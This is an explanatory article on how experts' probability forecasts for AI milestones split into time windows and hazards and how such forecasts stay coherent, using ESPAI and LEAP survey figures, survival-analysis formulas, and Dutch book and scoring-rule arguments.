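# Coherence of cumulative and interval probability forecasts for AI milestones elicited from experts

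## Deadline forecasts for AI milestones

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence usually give the probability that machines will have a particular capability by a given year. Researchers collect these forecasts from experts by survey, and governments and companies use them. An expert who gives probabilities for several such deadlines also implies a probability for each interval between them, and these implied probabilities are often inconsistent with other answers from the same expert or group.

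Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that a machine will be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance that one will by the end of 2035. These forecasts imply a 30% chance that machines first become able to do this between 2031 and 2035. If they still can't by the end of 2030, the chance that they will by the end of 2035 is 37.5%, which is the 30% divided by the 80% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without such a machine.

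An expert with one consistent view of when a machine electrician will arrive can give three different probabilities, depending on the question. If the machine arrives by the end of 2030 in 20 of 100 equally likely futures, between 2031 and 2035 in 30, and later or never in 50, then the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is 50%. The chance of arrival between 2031 and 2035 is 30%, because this excludes the 20 earlier arrivals. Once we learn that 2030 has ended without a machine electrician, those 20 futures are ruled out, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

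Headlines can easily blur these questions. "Even odds of robot electricians in the early 2030s" would be wrong here, because the 50% includes every arrival before 2031. Headlines can just as easily drop a condition. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of work) was before 2100, and in which year they expected it if it did come before 2100. The median answers were 80% and 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the result under a heading that gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the condition, though the text below the heading states it correctly. Someone who gives those two answers thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not, because the 2050 date applies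 only to futures in which AGI arrives this century.

### The basic terms

A *milestone* is a defined AI capability whose first arrival someone is trying to date. The *cumulative probability* is the probability that the milestone has been reached by a stated date, such as 50% by 2035. A *window* is one of a series of consecutive periods with no gaps or overlaps. The *interval probability* is the probability, judged today, that the milestone is first reached within a given window, such as 30% for 2031 to 2035. The *hazard* is the probability that the milestone is reached within a window if it hasn't been reached earlier, which is 37.5% for 2031 to 2035 in this example. Any probability not assigned to a window is the probability that the milestone is reached after the last window or never.

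An expert's cumulative probabilities, plotted against the years, form a curve that cannot fall, because a milestone that has been reached by one year has also been reached by every later year. The curve may level off below 100%, since some milestones may never arrive. The steeper it is over a given period, the more likely the expert thinks the milestone is to arrive then. The interval probability for a window is how much the curve rises between the start and end of that window.

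The *median date* is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. Newspapers print this date, but it doesn't show how spread out the forecast is, because a steep curve and a shallow one can cross 50% in the same year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the curve instead. Its example, based on survey answers about the automation of all tasks or occupations, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. From these two points, a reader can see that the experts' uncertainty covers most of a century.

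"Median" also has a second use in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. The median *expert* is the person whose answer to a question falls in the middle of everyone's answers. So "the median expert gives 80%" describes the spread of opinion among people, while "the median date is 2047" describes a single curve, which may be one person's or the average of a group's curves.

### When a milestone counts as reached

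These numbers mean little without a test for whether the milestone has been reached. Two experts who expect the same technical progress may give different probabilities because one has in mind a laboratory demonstration and the other a product on sale. Without a test, nobody can later check who was right.

The wiring task is one of 39 specific tasks in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the longest-running survey of its kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey counted a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Wiring could therefore count as feasible even if no robot were doing it on a building site.

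Adoption is a separate event from feasibility, because it also requires buyers, a tolerable price, insurers and building inspectors who will accept the work, and usually years for people to install the technology and get used to it. Feasibility has to come first, and adoption may follow much later, so a forecast of one can't substitute for a forecast of the other. But feasibility can be hard to verify, because perhaps nobody has tested whether a laboratory could reach the milestone within a year if it tried. Observers may disagree about the answer for some time after the fact.

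The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses criteria that are easier to apply. One question is when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured on a benchmark run by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave this milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2030, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. A published measurement can settle the question as long as METR maintains its benchmark and extends it to tasks of that length.

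AGI has no such measure, so the institute lets its panel decide. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panelists agree that a commercially available system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This test is usable, but it makes the forecast partly a forecast of other people's opinions. In an early survey, the institute asked panelists which of several scenarios their fellow panelists would pick as closest to the state of AI in 2030, and first reported the answer for the "rapid progress" scenario as a plain probability. A critic who writes as titotal objected, and according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the corrected report gives 23% as the share of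 panelists that the average expert expected to choose that scenario. This expected share of votes is a different quantity from the probability that the scenario comes true.

### ESPAI and its two headline milestones

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run ESPAI four times. It writes individually to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. It drew them from two conferences in 2022 and has used six venues since 2023. The report on the newest wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but its survey answers date from December 2024.

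The Hungarian business outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for that wave, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. A low rate is worrying if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes its precautions: the invitation keeps the topic vague, respondents are paid, and in 2023 the team looked up demographic details of non-respondents to see how much they differed from respondents. These measures cannot fix another problem that Portfolio mentions. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

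The survey's best-known dates are for two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is reached when machines working without human help can do every task both better and at lower cost than people can. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For HLMI but not FAOL, respondents are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, a condition that reports of the HLMI dates commonly omit.

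Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, that some respondents may have read FAOL as requiring adoption, despite its wording. They base this on their experience of testing the questions. Reviews can also misstate the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes HLMI as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a far weaker requirement than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but the review presents it with the dates that ESPAI's respondents gave for the stronger one.

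| Answers collected | Respondents in the wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last wave come from Portfolio. Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 wave, which is the figure the survey team first published before moving it by a year after small changes to its code and data cleaning. The respondent counts cover whole waves, but most questions went to only a random subset of each wave's respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered questions about HLMI and 774 answered questions about FAOL.

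FAOL is forecast decades later than HLMI in every wave, though the two definitions seem to describe nearly the same state of the world. The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years closer in a little over one year. ESPAI's newest figure, 2042, records what researchers thought in December 2024, more than 18 months before it was published. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, so quoting it as the opinion of autumn 2026 would be a mistake.

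### LEAP

The AGI question above came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP surveys a standing panel repeatedly, whereas ESPAI draws a fresh sample each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public, and superforecasters also take part. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its participants included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed the first wave in the summer of 2025, so the institute can see whether the same people have changed their minds.

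LEAP's latest headline date, quoted above, is conditional. If a majority of panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065; the median superforecaster says 2047. Both medians are later than ESPAI's older date of 2042, but this does not show that experts grew more cautious between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026. LEAP surveys different people about a different milestone, which leaves out physical work but requires a commercial product and the agreement of a panel, and ESPAI's date is not conditional. When the institute asked the same panelists twice, nine months apart, about the overall impact of AI by 2040, their average expectations rose.

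### Who needs the windows

Grace and colleagues say such forecasts are for decision-makers in companies, universities and governments, from individual states up to international bodies. Most of them would prefer a tested model of AI progress to a poll, but no such model exists. AI Impacts argues that they have to guess anyway, since a decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully already relies on a guess about its future benefits and harms, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge. The argument is sound, but it only supports treating the forecasts as rough estimates, which is how AI Impacts itself describes them, and doesn't justify planning around an exact year. Few of the respondents, though knowledgeable about AI research, have any training in forecasting.

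The cumulative probability by the final date is often the least useful part of a forecast for a planner. For example, an education ministry deciding how many apprentice electricians to train may have two advisers who both give a 50% chance of machine electricians by 2035. One expects most of that chance to fall before 2031, while today's apprentices are still training or have only just qualified. The other expects almost all of it to fall after 2031, which leaves the ministry time to train another intake or two and then reassess. These forecasts support opposite decisions, and the ministry can distinguish them only if it knows how each adviser divides the 50% between the two periods.

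The ministry will also have to update its forecast if 2030 ends without a machine electrician. The 30% chance that the expert in the opening example gave for the following five years was correct at the time, but it will then be out of date even if nothing else has been learned. The probability to plan with on 1 January 2031 will be 37.5%, which is 30% divided by the 80% chance that no machine electrician would exist by then.

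## Splitting a forecast into time windows

The arithmetic that took the ministry from 30% to 37.5% works for any number of deadlines and windows of any length. For example, another expert might say at the end of 2026 that a machine electrician has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 45% chance by the end of 2035 and a 70% chance by the end of 2045. Her dates define three windows (2027 to 2030, 2031 to 2035, and 2036 to 2045) and an open-ended period after 2045.

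### From deadlines to windows

Let T be the unknown date on which the milestone first arrives. The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance the expert gives today that T falls on or before date t. Weather forecasters use the same function. For example, *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) applies it to the hours until a river rises above its flood threshold.

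If a window opens straight after date a and closes at date b, then

interval probability = F(b) − F(a)

hazard = (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

The term 1 − F(a) is the chance that the milestone has still not arrived at date a. For a window that opens on the day of the forecast, F(a) is zero, so the hazard and the interval probability are the same number. If L is the last date the expert gave, then

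remainder = 1 − F(L)

Applied to the expert's three answers, the formulas give:

| Window | Length | Cumulative probability at its end | Interval probability | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 4 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 5 years | 45% | 25% | 25 / 80 = 31.25% |
| 2036–2045 | 10 years | 70% | 25% | 25 / 55 = 45.5% |
| After 2045, or never | open | | 30% (remainder) | |

The interval probabilities and the remainder add up to 100% because every possible future falls in exactly one row. The hazards add up to 96.7%, but that sum isn't the probability of any event, because each hazard is a share of a smaller group of futures than the one before.

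These formulas come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. In medicine the event is often death, so 1 − F(a) is the chance that a patient is still alive at date a. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, divide patients' follow-up time into adjoining intervals, define the same quantities for each interval, and estimate the hazards from many patients' records. Someone forecasting machine electricians has no such records, because a first arrival happens only once. The formulas therefore only rearrange her opinion and can't make it better informed, though they may reveal that her numbers imply something she doesn't believe.

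### From hazards back to deadlines

Some people find it easier to think about one window at a time, asking how likely the milestone is in the early 2030s if it hasn't come by then. To turn hazards into cumulative probabilities, multiply the chances of non-arrival:

1 − F(b) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

Here h₁ is the hazard of the earliest window and hₖ that of the window that closes at date b. The expert's probability that there will be no machine electrician through 2030 is 0.80. Through 2035 it is 0.80 × 0.6875 = 0.55, and through 2045 it is 0.55 × 0.5455 = 0.30. Subtracting each from 1 gives her original forecasts of 20%, 45% and 70%.

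The same multiplication combines windows. The hazard from 2031 to 2045 is 1 − (0.6875 × 0.5455), or 62.5%. The original formula gives the same result when a is 2030 and b is 2045.

Any list of hazards between 0% and 100% produces a cumulative curve that never falls, whereas someone writing down cumulative probabilities can accidentally give 2035 a lower figure than 2030. The next section explains the consequences of that mistake. Hazards are less convenient for a reader who only wants to know the chance by 2045, because it depends on every hazard up to that date, and an error in the first hazard affects the cumulative probabilities for all later dates.

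### Yearly rates

The hazards in the table rise from 20% to 31.25% to 45.5%, but the windows differ in length. The window from 2027 to 2030 is four years long, while the one from 2036 to 2045 is ten, which gives a milestone more time to arrive. The rising hazards therefore don't necessarily mean that the forecaster expects progress to keep accelerating.

A fairer comparison asks what constant yearly chance of arrival, r, would produce each hazard, h. Over a window of n years the milestone fails to arrive with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and this has to equal 1 − h. So

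r = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/n)

For 2027 to 2030, the fourth root of 0.80 is about 0.946, so the yearly rate r is about 5.4%. The rate is about 7.2% for 2031 to 2035 and about 5.9% for 2036 to 2045. The expert's yearly rate rises and then falls, while her window hazard rises throughout.

Dividing the hazard by the number of years gives a yearly chance that is too low. For 2036 to 2045 it gives 4.5%. Because each year's chance applies only to the futures in which no machine electrician has yet arrived, 4.5% a year produces a hazard of about 37% over ten years, rather than 45.5%.

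Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare intervals of different lengths. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records how long each patient was at risk within each interval, to estimate events per unit of time. Such rates are usually continuous, meaning they apply at every instant rather than once a year. For a constant rate, the conversion is −ln(1 − h) / n, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the machine-electrician forecast, this gives 5.6%, 7.5% and 6.1%. These are only slightly higher than the yearly chances, but the gap widens as the rates grow, so anyone comparing forecasts from two sources should check whether each uses yearly chances or continuous rates.

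Both conversions assume that the rate stays constant within a window, but the expert didn't say that it does. She may think 2036 is far more likely than 2045, and we can't tell from her three answers. The section on fitting covers how to choose a curve between the answers.

Yearly rates are most useful when a survey fixes the probabilities and asks for the dates. If an expert gives the dates by which a milestone has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving, the window hazards are 25%, 33.3% and 50%, whatever the dates are. With the more common 10%, 50% and 90%, they are always 10%, 44.4% and 80%. The hazards rise because of the probabilities the survey fixed, so only the lengths of the windows reflect the expert's opinion.

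Two forecasts given as 25%, 50% and 75% dates have the same window hazards, but the yearly rate rises in one and falls in the other. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* gives 2027, 2034 and 2045 for an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The yearly rate is 5.6% between 2027 and 2034 and 6.1% between 2034 and 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's dates as 2028, 2030 and 2034 for the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricting the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. If these dates were one person's forecast, the yearly rate would be 18.4% between 2028 and 2030 and 15.9% between 2030 and 2034.

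The blog post's earliest window is harder to convert because its length depends on when the author made the forecast and what he meant by "by 2027". If he wrote at the end of 2025 and meant the end of 2027, 25% over two years is 13.4% a year. If he meant the start of 2027, the whole 25% falls within one year. Forecasts with no date, or with only a year as the deadline, often leave the window's length unclear.

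### Why a falling rate need not mean slower progress

The expert's machine-electrician forecast can drop from 7.2% to 5.9% even if she doesn't expect progress to slow down after 2035. Suppose she thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the fast one, a machine electrician has a 20% chance of arriving each year until it comes, and in the slow one it has a 2% chance. Progress doesn't slow down in either world. Her forecast for the coming year is 11%, the average of the two rates. If ten years pass without a machine electrician, her probability for the fast world falls from 50% to about 12%, and her forecast for the eleventh year is only 4.1%.

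This effect has already complicated research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. After later analyses fitted more flexible curves, Ord concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that these curves can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty and averaging constant hazards of different sizes makes the combined hazard appear to fall, as Ord had noted in a footnote to the earlier paper.

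The objection also applies to milestone forecasts, and more strongly to group forecasts. A panel's average curve combines early and late forecasts, so its yearly rate can decline even if every panelist's own rate is constant.

### When a window passes without the milestone

Suppose that 2030 ends without a machine electrician and the expert has learned nothing else. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is now 25 out of 80, or 31.25%, and her chance by the end of 2045 is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. For any date t after 2030, the rule is

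new F(t) = (F(t) − F(2030)) / (1 − F(2030))

The old probabilities go on the right-hand side. The same rule applies again if 2035 passes in the same way:

| If no machine electrician has arrived by the end of | Chance by the end of 2035 | Chance by the end of 2045 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (the original forecast) | 45% | 70% | 30% |
| 2030 | 31.25% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 2035 | ruled out | 45.5% | 54.5% |

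The expert is keeping to her original forecast when she lowers 45% to 31.25% at the end of 2030. Her 2026 answers already implied a 31.25% chance that the milestone would occur in 2031 to 2035 if it had not occurred by then. If she still gave 45% for 2035, her forecast would have changed, because she would be giving five years the same probability she had earlier given nine. Her yearly rate for those five years would be 11.3% instead of 7.2%.

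This affects how to interpret repeated surveys. ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 waves. Six years without HLMI should by themselves have moved the date somewhat later, so the nearly unchanged date suggests a small shift in opinion towards earlier arrival. The comparison is limited because the two waves used different samples of researchers.

In practice, the expert will also see a great deal of other evidence over the four years. The 31.25% is then a baseline, and the difference between it and her actual answer at the end of 2030 measures how much that evidence changed her opinion. The division by 0.80 already includes everything that four years without a machine electrician imply about whether progress is fast or slow. If she then lowers the result because the machine electrician has not appeared, she counts its non-arrival twice. She needs some other reason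 to lower it, such as robots doing worse in trials than she had expected.

### "Within ten years"

Many questions about AI specify a length of time instead of a date. "Within ten years" means 2027 to 2036 in a question asked at the end of 2026, but 2031 to 2040 in one asked at the end of 2030. The two answers therefore cover different windows, which share six years.

The machine-electrician forecast shows that comparing answers about the next ten years can be misleading when they are given in different years. If the yearly rate is constant within each window, the expert's chance of arrival within ten years is 48% at the end of 2026 and 49% at the end of 2030, given no machine electrician by then and no other news. Two surveys with this wording would show almost no change, even though her probability of arrival by any given date after 2030 has fallen. Comparing them properly requires converting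 both answers to calendar dates and then removing the years that have passed.

Her median date also moves later, from the middle of 2037 in the original forecast to the spring of 2041 after 2030 has passed, so the machine electrician is a little over ten years away both times. A forecaster who believes in a constant yearly chance will keep putting the milestone the same number of years away for as long as it fails to arrive. She doesn't contradict herself by doing so, though people like to mock AI forecasters for it.

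She may still be wrong. At 6% a year, the median arrival date is always about eleven years away, and the chance of 50 years without an arrival is under 5%. Someone who had repeated the forecast for 50 such years would have good reason to doubt the 6%.

### What the remainder contains

The expert's remaining 30% covers arrival in 2046, arrival in the twenty-third century and no arrival at all. It would be wrong to report that she gives a 30% chance that machines will never wire a house, because she wasn't asked whether they ever would. Some surveys do ask this. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey that let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The "never" answers cause their own difficulties when researchers fit curves.

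Suppose she assigns 10 of her 30 points to "never". Her curve then levels off at 90%. If 2045 passes without a machine electrician, "never" accounts for a third of the remaining probability, and its share grows with each further decade without one. Her yearly rate must eventually fall towards zero, even if she believes that a machine electrician will come fairly soon if it is possible at all.

A remainder also makes it impossible to calculate an average arrival date. Moving all 30 points from 2046 to 2146 would make the average 30 years later without changing any of the expert's three answers. If even one point belongs to "never", the average doesn't exist. The remainder doesn't affect her median date, because her curve crosses 50% before 2045.

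Taggart and colleagues reach a similar result for forecasts that stop at a fixed horizon. A flood model may run for 168 hours, and when it predicts no flood in that time, the forecaster knows only that any flood will come later. They show that one can still score median dates and other percentiles in a way that rewards honest forecasters, but they prove that no comparable method exists for the average under these conditions. This is one of the better reasons to report medians, as surveys of AI experts usually do.

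If the cumulative probability at the last date is below 50%, we can conclude only that the median date is later or that there isn't one.

### Dates that apply only if the milestone arrives

LEAP asks experts how likely it is that there will be agreement before 2100 that AGI exists and, separately, when that agreement would come if it does come by then. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

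Suppose that one person held all these views. Let H be the horizon, here the end of 2099, and let G(t) be the chance of arrival by date t on the assumption that the milestone arrives by H. Then

F(t) = F(H) × G(t)

The chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the chance by the end of 2099 is 80%. This person's forecast is therefore 20% for each of four windows (up to 2039, 2040 to 2050, 2051 to 2065, and 2066 to 2099) and 20% for no agreement by the end of 2099.

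The unconditional median is the date by which the total probability reaches 50%. G(t) must then equal 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, which happens between 2050 and 2065. If the person spreads the probability evenly over those years, the unconditional median is 2057 or 2058. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore gives a date seven or eight years too early.

The remaining 20% includes futures in which AGI comes after 2099 or never, but also futures in which AGI exists and most panelists refuse to call it that. Similarly, 2050 is the date at which the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be some years after the first system that qualifies. The institute's page also describes the milestone in two ways. The main text sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote sets a higher bar of outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

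The condition matters more when the probability for the whole period is lower. In LEAP's following wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The institute reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance before the end of 2050 and, if it happens, even odds that it does so by 2035. Someone who held both views would put the chance by 2035 at 31%. The public's probability for the whole period was 35%. Someone who answers 35% has no overall median date before 2051, whatever year they name when told to assume that the event occurs.

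### Medians of a panel do not multiply

Reporting the 40% for AGI by 2050 as the median panelist's view would be a mistake. The panelist with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other, so the 40% may not match any real panelist's forecast.

In a hypothetical panel of three, Ana gives AGI an 80% chance of coming before 2100 and, if it does, a 20% chance of coming by 2050. Ben gives 60% and 50%, and Carla gives 95% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, and their product is 40%. But the implied probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 16% for Ana, 30% for Ben and 85.5% for Carla, so the panel's median is 30%. If the answers to the first question stayed the same but the answers to the second were 90% for Ana, 20% for Ben and 50% for Carla, the published medians would not change, but the panel's median for AGI by 2050 would rise to 47.5%.

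Published medians alone are not enough to distinguish these panels. The solution is to do the arithmetic for each panelist first and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its work on catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. It divided each respondent's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by their probability of one from any cause, and the median share in a scenario of rapid AI progress was 67%. Dividing the published median for an AI-related catastrophe this century (10%) by the one for any cause (15%) also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results.

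Subtraction fails in the same way, so it is risky to split a panel's median forecast into windows. Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance that a machine electrician will arrive by 2030 and a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2035, Ben gives 20% and 60%, and Carla gives 50% and 55%. Subtracting the 2030 median of 20% from the 2035 median of 55% gives a 35% chance of arrival between 2031 and 2035. But the panelists' own probabilities for that window are 10%, 40% and 5%, with a median of 10%.

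Means work better than medians here because the mean of the panelists' interval probabilities always equals the difference between their mean cumulative probabilities, and the means for all the windows and the remainder add up to 100%. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) uses medians for experts' forecasts of single events but means where experts spread their probability over several outcomes, so that the totals are 100%. Means don't solve the problem of LEAP's two-part question, though, because the product of two means generally differs from the mean of the products. Ana, Ben and Carla's original answers about AGI have means of 78.3% and 53.3%, which multiply to 41.8%, while the mean of their individual probabilities for AGI by 2050 is 43.8%.

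## What coherence requires and why it matters

We can calculate the probability that a milestone arrives within a time window from any numbers an expert gives, even ones that no single view of the future could produce. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a set of probabilities *coherent* when one probability distribution yields all of them. An expert's forecasts are coherent if she can divide 100 imaginary futures among the possible arrival dates in a way that matches every probability she gave.

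Incoherent forecasts cause practical problems. Suppose an adviser tells the education ministry that there is a 40% chance that machines will be able to do electricians' work by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance that they will by the end of 2035. The ministry's plans would then depend on which figure an official happened to use, and subtracting the first figure from the second would give a −10% chance that the milestone is reached between those dates.

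### The rules

Five rules cover most forecasts by deadline. Each is listed here with answers that break it.

- Cumulative probabilities never fall as the deadline moves later. The adviser's 40% and 30% break this rule.
- No interval probability is negative. An expert says 45% by the end of 2035 and, in reply to a separate question, 50% for 2031 to 2035. Neither number looks odd, but together they leave −5% for the years up to 2030.
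- The windows and the remainder add up to 100%. An expert who gives 25% for the years up to 2030, 30% for 2031 to 2035, 30% for 2036 to 2045 and 30% for later or never has handed out 115%.
- The windows up to a date add up to the cumulative probability for that date. An expert who gives 20% for the years up to 2030, 25% for 2031 to 2035 and 55% for arrival by the end of 2035 has given two answers, 45% and 55%, to the same question.
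- A milestone that implies another is never the more likely of the two by the same date. A machine that can do every job an electrician does can also wire a new house, so nobody should give the first 30% by 2035 and the second 25%.

The rule against falling cumulative probabilities is a case of the rule about implication, because arrival by 2030 implies arrival by 2035. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls the general rule "No Drop". For example, nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. The implication is obvious with novels and dates, but whether one AI milestone implies another can be debatable, as with HLMI and FAOL.

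Checking answers two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose an expert says there is an 80% chance that machine electricians will exist by 2035, a 70% chance that machine plumbers will, and a 40% chance that both will. Any two of these answers are consistent with each other, but all three are not. If machine electricians exist in 80 of 100 possible futures and machine plumbers exist in 70, both must exist in at least 50, so 40% is too low.

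The rules apply only to answers based on the same information and assumptions. If an expert assumes undisturbed scientific progress when she answers for 2030 but not for 2035, she can give the later date a lower probability without contradicting herself.

### The betting argument

The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke the laws of probability, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s. Their argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out in detail, treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance should regard 40 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens.

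The adviser who says 40% by 2030 and 30% by 2035 will therefore buy a ticket on the first date for 40 cents and sell one on the second for 30 cents, which leaves her 10 cents down before either ticket is settled.

| Machine electrician arrives | Her 2030 ticket pays | She owes on the 2035 ticket | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| 2031 to 2035 | nothing | $1 | −$1.10 |
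| Later or never | nothing | nothing | −$0.10 |

Philosophers call this set of trades a Dutch book, and the person on the other side profits without needing an opinion about robots. Someone whose probabilities for the windows and the remainder add up to 115% would likewise pay $1.15 for a set of tickets of which exactly one pays a dollar, a certain loss of 15 cents. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs this result, because coherence would be no protection if coherent people could also be led into a guaranteed loss.

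One objection is that the adviser can refuse to bet. She might also meet someone who trades in the opposite direction, buying her 2030 ticket for 40 cents and selling her the 2035 ticket for 30, which would gain her at least 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek raised this mirror-image argument and also answered it. Sensible people accept trades on better terms than their own prices, so a coherent person who gives both dates 35% would make the same sure gain from the same pair of trades, without being open to the adviser's sure loss.

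Money is also an imperfect measure of what people want. The encyclopedia describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, so he can find each bet fair and still reject the set. Defenders reply by measuring payoffs in utility, meaning how much he values each result, or by keeping the stakes small. But Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with very small bets.

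The loss is better treated as a symptom of inconsistency. Ramsey objected that an incoherent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The 2035 ticket pays whenever the 2030 ticket does, and in some other futures too, so pricing it lower is a mistake even if nobody ever offers a trade. David Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) compares this mistake to believing one claim while disbelieving that either it or some other claim is true.

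According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even this version of the argument assumes a link between beliefs and the value people put on bets, but it is defensible for those who accept that link. The link is easy to accept for forecasts that a ministry will use to make choices. Another objection is that full coherence asks too much of anyone, because it requires certainty about every logical truth, however obscure. This objection has little force against the rules about dates, but an expert could reasonably fail to notice that one complicated milestone implies another.

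### The accuracy argument

The philosopher James Joyce thought an argument about bets was the wrong way to justify a rule about belief. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), he tried to show instead that incoherent beliefs are less accurate than they need to be.

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts is squared error. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared difference between that number and the forecast, added up over all the events. The adviser's 40% and 30% can then compete with a coherent forecast of 35% for both dates:

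| Machine electrician arrives | Penalty for 40% and 30% | Penalty for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |
| 2031 to 2035 | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 | 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545 |
| Later or never | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |

The coherent forecast has a lower penalty than the adviser's in every row, so she can already know, without learning anything about robots, that it will score better.

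Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and that no coherent forecast has such an alternative. De Finetti had shown this for squared error. Their theorem extends it to every *proper* scoring rule, meaning a continuous rule under which forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Squared error is proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not, because someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.47 for reporting 65%.

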